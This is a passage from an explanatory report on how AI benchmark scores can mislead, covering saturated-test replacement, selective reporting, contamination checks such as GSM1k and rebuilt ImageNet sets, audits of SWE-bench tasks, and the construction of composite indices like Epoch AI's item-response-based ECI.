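### Replacing saturated tests

A tracker's scores change meaning whenever it replaces a saturated test. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September, both because of saturation. Of the ten tests in its January 2026 index, only AA-Omniscience remained under the same name in October. Revised or harder versions had replaced three others.

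Scores on the Artificial Analysis index usually fall when a new version introduces new tests. The Decoder reported that the top score dropped from 73 to 50 when the January version came out. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and 51 on a later version in September. Plotting scores from different versions as one series would make AI appear to be getting worse.

Replacing saturated tests makes progress look faster within one version of an index. Suppose an index averages two tests, and over a year the best scores rise from 95% to 97% on one and from 20% to 50% on the other. The index rises by 16 points. If the first test is replaced with one on which scores rose from 10% to 40%, the index rises by 30 points for the same models.

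Two September 2026 revisions of the Artificial Analysis index give a rough idea of how much changing the tests affects the gap between models. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points on the first revision and by 6 on the second, which replaced two of the tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Rounding may account for some of the difference.

Older models can also lack scores on a new version of an index. Raschka, whose gallery of models includes these index scores, notes that a model may have a score on the previous version but none on version 5.0. Epoch AI's index keeps the old tests and links them statistically to new ones, which avoids sudden drops in the scale. But some critics attribute the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index to a change in the mix of tests.

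### Tests that are cheap to score

Adamczewski divides benchmarks by whether a program, a language model or a person scores the answers. Almost all traditional benchmarks use programs, because paying people to grade thousands of answers was too expensive. No test in the current Artificial Analysis index depends on human graders. Programs score the tests that make up 40% of the index's weight, and language models do at least some of the scoring on the rest.

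Benchmarks' reliance on automatically checked tasks probably makes general progress look faster than it is. Developers can use automatic checks as rewards in reinforcement learning, so models get more direct practice on these tasks. The tasks are also concentrated in a few fields, and Burnham says benchmarks outside maths, science and coding have been rare.

The size of the bias is uncertain, because progress is not slow on every test that needs human graders. People grade both GDPval, a set of office tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Burnham described GDPval as close to saturated, while on the Remote Labor Index models were far from producing acceptable work. Most Remote Labor Index projects require images or other media, so the difference may be due more to the type of work than to the scoring.

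### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for selective reporting is for an independent group to run the tests and publish the results, whatever they are. Epoch AI does this, but only for models it can access, so its results leave out models that developers kept internal, such as Google's PaLM. It also leaves the most expensive tests to others. Independent runs can also introduce errors. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models cut answers short or returned errors, and that these problems were worse for a newer model. Such faults can make recent progress look slower than it is.

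Fixed settings make comparisons fairer, but they can lower some models' scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a score 23 points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service test, when it used its own interface instead of the standard one. Epoch AI therefore suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out what the best models can do. For its index, it keeps a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort. This gives models with more settings more chances at a lucky result, much as private testing does on Arena.

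Minimum coverage rules stop a developer from getting a high rank with one or two good results. Epoch AI requires a model to have scores on at least four benchmarks for its general index, and at least two scores between 5% and 95% for an index of a single field. The general index's rule does not specify which four benchmarks, so all four results could still be favourable. Epoch AI also leaves out all models from before 2023 because the data are too sparse.

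Publishing poor results as well as good ones would address selective reporting directly. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to let each provider test no more than about three variants at a time. Arena's policy partly meets these demands, since nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Reporting standards can also expose gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists how many models and benchmarks each of 35 developers has reported on. But a missing result may mean that the developer never ran the test or that it withheld the score. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends outside audits as a check on selective disclosure. To detect withheld scores, auditors would need the developer's internal records of every test it ran.

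## Rebuilt test sets and how much of the gain is real

Even when an independent group runs a test and publishes every result, the scores can be too high, because developers may have adapted their models to that test's questions. Researchers can check for this by writing a new test by the original method and comparing the same models' scores on both versions. A lower score on the new test can mean that the model is overfitted (too closely adapted to the old questions) or that the new questions are harder. Researchers cannot tell which from one model's result, but they often can from the pattern across several models, as in this invented example.

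| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| New test, if its questions are harder | 48% | 71% | 92% |
| New test, if high scores came from tuning to the old one | 58% | 73% | 80% |
| New test, if only B's developer trained on the old questions | 60% | 70% | 95% |

Harder questions lower every model's score. Here they lower each model's log-odds by 0.5, which takes 12 points off model A's score and only 3 off model C's. Years of tuning to one test would instead make the drop grow with the old score, because the newest and highest-scoring models have had the most tuning. If only one developer's models drop, that developer's training data probably included the old questions or close copies.

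### New photographs for old image tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten categories. They drew new images from the same sources and repeated the original labelling instructions, collecting 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. When allowed five guesses per image, the best ImageNet model of 2018 scored 90% on the new images, about the same as the 2013 contest winner scored on the old ones.

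Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

- The adaptivity gap is the model's score on the old test minus the score it would get on unlimited fresh images of the old kind.
- The distribution gap is that second score minus the score it would get on unlimited images of the new kind.
- The generalisation gap is what remains, the luck of which new images ended up in the test.

Luck explains little of the drop in scores, since it moves a score on 10,000 images by only about one point either way. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the rankings barely changed. This suggests that adaptivity, the fitting of models to the old test through repeated use, was not the main cause either, since it should have made later models drop further.

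| Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: best on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10: best on the old test | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: an older method without deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test set.

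Gains were larger on the new images only when measured in percentage points. Between the two ImageNet models in the table, accuracy rose 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones, but the log-odds gains were 1.32 and 1.20. For CIFAR-10, the log-odds gains were 2.34 and 2.06. On the log-odds scale, about 90% of the progress therefore carried over to the new images, so a little overfitting is possible.

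### A copy of a school mathematics test

GSM8K, published by OpenAI in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write a similar set, called GSM1k, without help from language models. From 2,108 drafts, they kept 1,205 problems that passed several checks and whose answers matched GSM8K's in size.

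They also did more than Recht and colleagues to show that the two tests were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both tests.

The worst models scored about eight points lower on GSM1k. For a model that solves 90% of the problems, the standard error on 1,205 problems is under one point, so chance cannot explain a drop that large. The losses were concentrated in certain model families, especially Microsoft's Phi and the French company Mistral's models, and appeared at nearly every size in those families. Frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing, and several Claude models did slightly better on the new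 problems.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to lose more points on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. This relationship accounts for about a third of the variation in the losses, so memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic, and Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved over half of the new problems.

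Frontier developers may have kept GSM8K out of their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had been trained on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for only its largest model. If they are right, a model that scores equally on both tests can solve new problems but may still have been trained on the old ones.

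An easier check is to alter known questions. Zhang and colleagues describe "functional" tests, in which a program puts new numbers into each question every time a model takes the test. These tests suggest substantial contamination on the MATH competition problems, even among frontier models. New numbers can expose a memorised answer, but a model that has memorised the method for that one problem would still pass.

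### Questions newer than the model

Outsiders can rarely check whether a model's training data contain test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public figures on this overlap. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using questions written after the training data were collected, which the model cannot have memorised. Annual mathematics contests provide such questions, and LiveCodeBench takes them from programming contests.

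*MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on recent contests. Many scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, than expected from their 2025 AIME results. *MathArena* takes this as a sign of contamination. But each edition has only 30 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of nine points. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems, because an unusually hard set of problems would lower all their scores together.

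A test of one model shows how much old and new contests can differ besides whether the model could have seen the problems in training. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), the model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which came after its training cutoff.

| | Reached an answer | Correct when it did | Correct when it did not |
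|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–2024 | 62.0% | 90.3% | 6.6% |
| 2025 | 36.7% | 100% | 0% |

The model did worse on the new problems because it more often failed to finish its reasoning. The paper suggests that the 6.6% reflects partly memorised answers. These add only 2.5 points to the score on the older problems, a small part of the 22-point difference. Memorisation may have contributed more if having seen a problem also helped the model finish its reasoning.

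Results for written proofs are also mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems published before its cutoff. All the models tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the effect was inconsistent or reversed on two regional olympiads. Contamination alone should not make older problems harder, so the difficulty of the contests must also have varied.

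For software, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested systems on recent issues from public code projects. A top system solved 23% of the issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 19% of those from other projects, while leading systems at the time solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified. Familiarity with the projects could explain the four-point difference, but not most of the drop from SWE-bench Verified. Some of that drop may come from task selection, because experts had screened SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests.

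*SWE-rebench* (2025) makes such comparisons cleaner by running every model five times with the same prompts and software. It also flags any result that includes issues created before the model's release. This rule is cautious, since training data usually end some time before release. However, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) notes that variants of SWE-bench have to give up breadth to stay recent.

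Open research problems protect better against memorisation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 conjectures that had no known proof in August 2026, so no model with an earlier cutoff can have memorised a proof. As the conjectures are resolved, later models will have to be compared on the ones that remain.

### Practice on the type of task

New questions can show whether a model has memorised answers, but not how much it has practised the type of task. A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions will do better on both the old test and its copy. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this kind of preparation in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it legitimate but think it leads to misleading comparisons.

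They compared 56 openly available base models, which are models without the later training that turns them into chatbots. They fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

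Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The extra training also moved models in the rankings by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU.

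Two further experiments support the view that practice had caused the newer models' lead. When the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models gained a similar advantage over the rest, and the advantage disappeared once all of them had the training. The researchers also changed the question format on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no lead under the usual method, which takes the answer to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. They had a large lead when the same questions listed lettered options, as MMLU does. Memorised answers would not explain why the lead depended on the format.

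The best score at each level of compute had risen considerably since November 2023, but the improvement was only a sixth as large once all models had received the same extra training. The comparison holds compute constant, so the five-sixths reduction does not apply to progress as a whole. Models with more compute still scored higher after the extra training.

On GSM8K, the older models may also have acquired a real skill that the newer ones already had, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the test format. The case that the extra training taught only exam technique is stronger for MMLU. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) points out that the extra training questions for MMLU are largely about reading comprehension. They are therefore unlikely to have taught the academic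 facts that MMLU covers.

After training on 64,000 multiple-choice examples, models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 6 × 10^20 operations of compute instead of 10^22. Some abilities described as emergent, because they seem to appear suddenly in larger models, may therefore have been present in smaller models that could not handle the test format.

Wang and Heckel prepare models equally for a test without using a separate training set, because the choice of set can change scores by more than 16 points. They train each model on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. To check for overfitting to the test, they train on half of the questions and find nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

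They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and to versions that other groups had trained further to improve reasoning. Those versions reportedly led the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost vanished after equal preparation. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Further training can therefore add ability that brief practice does not, at least when there is a better model to learn from.

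### Audits of the tests

A new test built to the same flawed design as the old one will have the same flaws. An Oxford-led review of 445 benchmark papers, covered in The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*, found weaknesses in almost all of them. Such flaws can change rankings as well as scores. Stanford (2025) describes a statistical search for bad questions in nine benchmarks. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after corrections.

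OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found two main types of fault. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected correct fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning included a recollection of the software version that introduced the parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

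OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer signs of contamination there. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Software agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

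By the engineers' count, only 66% of the tasks are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include at least 14 points from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, but this was the engineers' most common label for only 9.4% of tasks, so models probably passed other broken tasks by guessing or remembering requirements that the description left out.

Careful review does not prevent such faults. People spent an average of three hours checking each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, yet Gabor used a language model to flag 15 tasks with weak tests (*Every Benchmark is Broken*). In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a series of reviews to provide consistent information on benchmark quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart announced grades for four benchmarks, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four others received no verdict because too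 little about them had been disclosed. Epoch AI did not choose these benchmarks at random, so the grades do not show what share of all benchmarks is flawed.

### How much of the gain survives

| Kind of test | Check | What remains of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | New images | About 90% in log-odds |
| School mathematics, frontier models | New problems | Nearly all |
| School mathematics, most overfitted models | New problems | All but about 8 points |
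| MMLU and GSM8K, open models at equal compute | Equal preparation | About a sixth |
| Contest mathematics, small models with further training | Equal preparation | Little, except after learning from a stronger model |
| Research mathematics | Corrected answers | Nearly all |
| Software repair | Fresh issues and audits | Uncertain, especially for the latest gains |

The entry for research mathematics is based on FrontierMath. Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 338 current problems in June 2026 and left 203 unchanged. Models reached 94% by September, which means they missed about 20 problems. Even if all 20 were among the unchanged problems, models would have solved 90% of those. The faults also could not have lowered early scores by much, since a model that solved 2% of the problems at release would have solved only about 3.5% of the sound ones.

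Some faults in software tests lower scores and others raise them, so neither the true level nor the true gain is clear. Broken tasks make up only about a third of SWE-Bench Pro, so they cannot fully explain the 57-point rise in its scores. The six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified is small enough that contamination could explain it.

The equal-preparation studies used open models, most of them far smaller than frontier models. Outsiders can't easily repeat the studies on the leading closed models, whose developers may have trained them on private practice tasks that nobody else has. We therefore don't know how much of those models' recent gains comes from such practice.

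## How composite capability indices are built

A leaked or faulty test distorts a composite index less than it would distort a measure based on that test alone, but combining tests does not remove a bias that most of them share, such as one caused by training on a common question format.

The simplest design is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis sorts its nine tests into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each making up a quarter of the index. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with a weight of 15%, raises the index by 1.5 points. The same gain on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long documents and has a weight of 5%, raises it by half a point. One test, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25. Dividing by 1,000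 instead would double the effect of every Elo gap on the index. These weights and conversions are judgements about what matters, and test scores cannot prove them right.

An average is fair as long as every model takes every test. Most published results are patchier, as in this invented example.

| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Average of tests taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% | – | 69% |
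| Model B | – | 73% | 27% | 50% |

Average scores can misrank models that were run on different tests. Model B beats model A by 23 points on the only test they share, yet its average is 19 points lower because it was run on the hard test instead of the easy one. Running the missing tests would solve this problem, as Stanford's HELM project largely did for 30 models, but outsiders can't test old models that developers have withdrawn or models they keep internal.

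An analyst can instead use the overlaps to estimate how hard each test is. In log-odds, model A's two scores are 2 units apart, so the medium test is 2 units harder than the easy one. Model B's scores are also 2 units apart, so the hard test is 2 units harder than the medium one. On the medium test, B is 1 unit ahead of A. If these gaps hold for both models, A would score 12% on the hard test and B would score 95% on the easy one. B would then average 65% over all three tests, compared with 50% for A.

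The whole comparison depends on the medium test. If B's developer had used unusually favourable settings on it, B's lead and the estimated difficulty of the hard test would both be too large. Real indices need many overlaps so that errors like this partly cancel out.

### The item response model

Examiners have long used item response models to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the idea to whole benchmarks with the equation

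expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases, and is steepest for tests whose questions are about equally hard. The log-odds of the expected score are simply α(C − D), so the invented example above is the special case in which every slope is 1.

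The paper fits this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths of it is empty. The researchers dropped models with three scores or fewer, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. They did not include release dates or training compute in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

The fit estimates 255 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between expected and actual scores. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so a gap of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the sum, while a gap of 20 points adds 0.04. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates.

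The location of zero and the size of a unit are conventions, as they are for temperature, and even perfect data would not determine them. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score, because only the difference C − D enters the equation. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves expected scores unchanged. The paper fixes the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

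On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Converted to the ECI scale, the paper's figure for GPT-4 is about 125. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the paper's scale but 20% higher on the converted one, so neither percentage is meaningful. Ratios between gaps are the same on both scales. For example, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

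The equation explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The estimates were fitted to those same scores, so METR's time horizons are a more independent check. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon explains 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85). Single benchmarks with enough data had a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and high correlations are easy to get from so few.

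Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI itself as an independent product to which Epoch AI holds full rights.

### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). In WeirdML, models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, and ARC-AGI is the set of grid puzzles described earlier.

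| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points between scores of 20% and 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For ARC-AGI at ECI 140, the exponent is 0.21 × (140 − 145.4) = −1.13, so the result is 1 / (1 + e^1.13), or 24%. The published figure is 25% because it was calculated using a slope with more decimal places.

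Turning the equation around gives the capability that a single score implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose one model was tested only on WeirdML and scored 59%, while another was tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%. The formula places both at about 150, although they share no test. Equal scores on different tests usually imply different capabilities.

| Score | Implied ECI if the test was WeirdML | Implied ECI if it was ARC-AGI |
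|---|---|---|
| 30% | 135 | 141 |
| 50% | 145 | 145 |
| 70% | 156 | 149 |
| 97% | 189 | 162 |
| 99% | 203 | 167 |

A score of 70% indicates higher capability on WeirdML, where scores rise slowly with capability, than on ARC-AGI, while a score of 30% indicates higher capability on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is more precise for models near its difficulty level, because an error of five percentage points around the middle of the scale shifts the implied ECI by 1 point on ARC-AGI and by 2.5 points on WeirdML. Scores near the top of the scale are unreliable on both tests. On ARC-AGI, the difference between 97% and 99% corresponds to five ECI points, a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

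These placements depend on the two benchmarks' difficulties being on the same scale, which requires models that took both tests or a chain of other tests linking them. Without either, an analyst could move every model and benchmark in one group up by 20 points without changing any expected score.

### The Bayesian version

Least squares gives a single best set of estimates. To show uncertainty, the original paper set each error bar by shifting one model's capability until a measure of misfit rose by 5%. That threshold was arbitrary, so the error bars did not correspond to a specific probability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the benefits of the Bayesian method, which Epoch AI adopted in November 2026.

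A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior for each unknown number, a statement of how plausible its possible values are before anyone looks at the scores. It then gives more weight to the values that predict the scores well. The ECI's priors amount to three assumptions:

- Capabilities and difficulties can lie anywhere in a wide range, with no value favoured.
- Slopes are always positive, so a more capable model never has a lower expected score. Benchmarks share information about what slopes are typical, which keeps a benchmark with few results from getting an extreme slope without good evidence.
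- Each benchmark has its own amount of noise, again with a typical level that the program learns from all of them.

The new method requires the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one while the program runs, instead of holding WinoGrande fixed. The program produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with more plausible sets appearing more often. It then rescales each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

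A model's published ECI is its average over all these sets. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so if the assumptions hold, the model's capability has a 90% chance of lying inside it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, and includes any uncertainty about how far apart they really are.

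Every set contains a capability for every model, so an analyst can compare two models by counting the sets in which one is ahead. Separate intervals for each model are less informative. For example, Epoch AI has published ranges of 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the overlap alone does not show how likely it is that Gemini is more capable.

The treatment of noise changed too. Epoch AI assumes that actual scores follow a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1, around the expected score μ. The typical distance from the expected score is

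standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A model that gets 45% when the equation expects 50% is unremarkable, while one that gets 94% when the equation expects 99% is a surprise. Least squares counted both misses equally.

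The index includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%. It then uses all of that model's scores, including those outside the range. The rule excludes models tested only on benchmarks that are far too easy or too hard for them, because such scores reveal little about a model's capability. The best models will find it harder to qualify as more benchmarks saturate. A score of 96% on GPQA Diamond, for instance, does not count towards the four.

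Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a new result can slightly change the scores of models that nobody has retested. Comparisons between new and old models should therefore use scores from the same release of the index. The ECI leaves out benchmarks scored in Elo because its equation requires scores between 0 and 1.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the ECI for single fields. Each version uses the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, but estimates models' capabilities from that field's benchmarks alone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The mathematics score means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170.

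### The problem of perfect scores

A beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first clips scores of 0% to 0.1% and scores of 100% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

The ECI implied by a perfect score depends on how the score is clipped. If a model's only result were a perfect score on ARC-AGI, its implied ECI would be 167 if the score were clipped to 99%, 178 if clipped to 99.9%, and 189 if clipped to 99.99%.

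In the full index, a model's other scores limit such jumps, but the clipping rule still has a good deal of influence under the beta distribution. For a model with a perfect score on a benchmark where σ_b is 10 points, moving the clip from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the likelihood of an expected score of 99%, relative to one of 90%, by a factor of about 140. Under least squares, the same change would hardly matter because it moves the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

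Clipping also changes every perfect score to 99.9%, however many questions the test has. A model that solves 95% of problems in the long run has a 13% chance of a perfect score on 40 problems and almost no chance on 1,000, so a perfect score on the longer test is stronger evidence of ability. A likelihood based on the numbers of right and wrong answers would account for this difference without clipping, but it would require question counts for every benchmark and would not suit benchmarks that give partial credit. Under Epoch AI's current rule, small differences in ECI between models with several perfect scores are not very reliable.

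### Whole benchmarks as single data points

Item response models normally use each test-taker's answer to each question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses only the average score on each benchmark, because question-level results are often unavailable. An AI model's results on MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions are therefore reduced to a single number. This average hides cases where strong models fail a particular question more often than weak ones, which is a common sign of a wrong answer key.

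The paper also points out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though the split adds no new information. Suppose a model's result on one benchmark implies a capability of 140 and its result on another implies 150. If both are equally informative, the best estimate is 145. If the second benchmark's developers publish it as two halves, the estimate rises to about 147.

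An item response index similarly gives more weight to a type of task when it includes several related benchmarks, such as two generations of the same puzzles. The Bayesian version gives noisy benchmarks less influence, but it still treats the errors on related benchmarks as independent. An item response index therefore has weights, as Artificial Analysis' average does, but they are harder to see because they depend on how many benchmarks of each type researchers happened to build and run.

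Difficulty is also hard to estimate for new benchmarks on which even the best models score near zero. If the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 1% on a new test, the test's difficulty could be 172 if its slope matches ARC-AGI's, or 207 if it matches WeirdML's. Scores near zero fit either combination of difficulty and slope, and the two can be told apart only as models improve. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason. FrontierMath Tier 4 was rated one of the hardest, and a model solved every problem in the revised version within a year.

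If a benchmark's estimated difficulty is too high, the first model to do well on it can get too high a capability score. Later results correct the difficulty estimate, which also changes that model's score. The newest models' scores are the most likely to be revised this way, because they depend more on benchmarks that few models have made progress on.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic built its own version of the index to check whether progress was accelerating when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the assessment, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and Anthropic combined them with Epoch AI's public data.

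Few models and benchmarks connect the internal results with the public ones, so the values are not directly comparable with the published ECI. If the estimated offset between the two were five points too high, every model with only internal results would be placed five points too high on the public scale. The gaps between those models would still be right, which is enough to compare one Anthropic model with the next.

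The score for Mythos Preview was imprecise even though it drew on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of them were easier than the model's level, where a small change in score implies a large change in capability, as with ARC-AGI at 97%. Different reasonable selections of benchmarks also made the model look stronger or weaker. Outsiders can check this effect in the public index by refitting it with other benchmarks, but they can't do so with tests that only Anthropic holds, which makes Anthropic's index weaker public evidence about acceleration.

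### People as test-takers

To give capability scores an everyday meaning, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, entered groups of people into the Rosetta Stone data as if they were models. It took the groups' scores from published studies.

| Group | Estimated capability | Models nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | just below Claude 3 Opus |
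| Domain expert | 2.54 | level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | far above every model in the data |

Most of these groups have only two to four scores. For top performers, the lab lists 90% on GeoBench, which tests whether someone can work out where a photograph was taken, by a leading player, and 90% on the MATH problems by a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medallist's score covers problems of every level, but the lab entered it for the hardest level, where a person would presumably do worse. The wide gap between top performers and GPT-5 is therefore very uncertain.

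The sensible order of the groups also depended on removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, which were easy for people but hard for models. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and experts. The equation infers a benchmark's difficulty mainly from how badly models do on it, so it treated these eight as difficult. Studies had mostly tested average people on common-sense tasks, such as a visual physics test on which three volunteers scored 100%, and skilled generalists on specialist exams such as GPQA Diamond, on which they scored 22%, slightly below guessing.

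The lab chose the benchmarks to make the human and machine orderings agree, so the agreement is not evidence that people and models belong on one scale. The table compares models with people on closed technical questions. Jobs also involve ambiguity, other people and long unfinished projects, and the lab warns that "domain expert level" does not mean a model can replace an expert.

In a follow-up, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the lab estimates the human groups' capabilities together with their uncertainty. It starts each benchmark's curve at the score expected from random guessing instead of at zero. It also requires an expert to be at least as good as a generalist, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. These rules prevent average humans from ranking above experts, but only by assumption. The data could not determine the order because only 6% of the possible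 scores exist.

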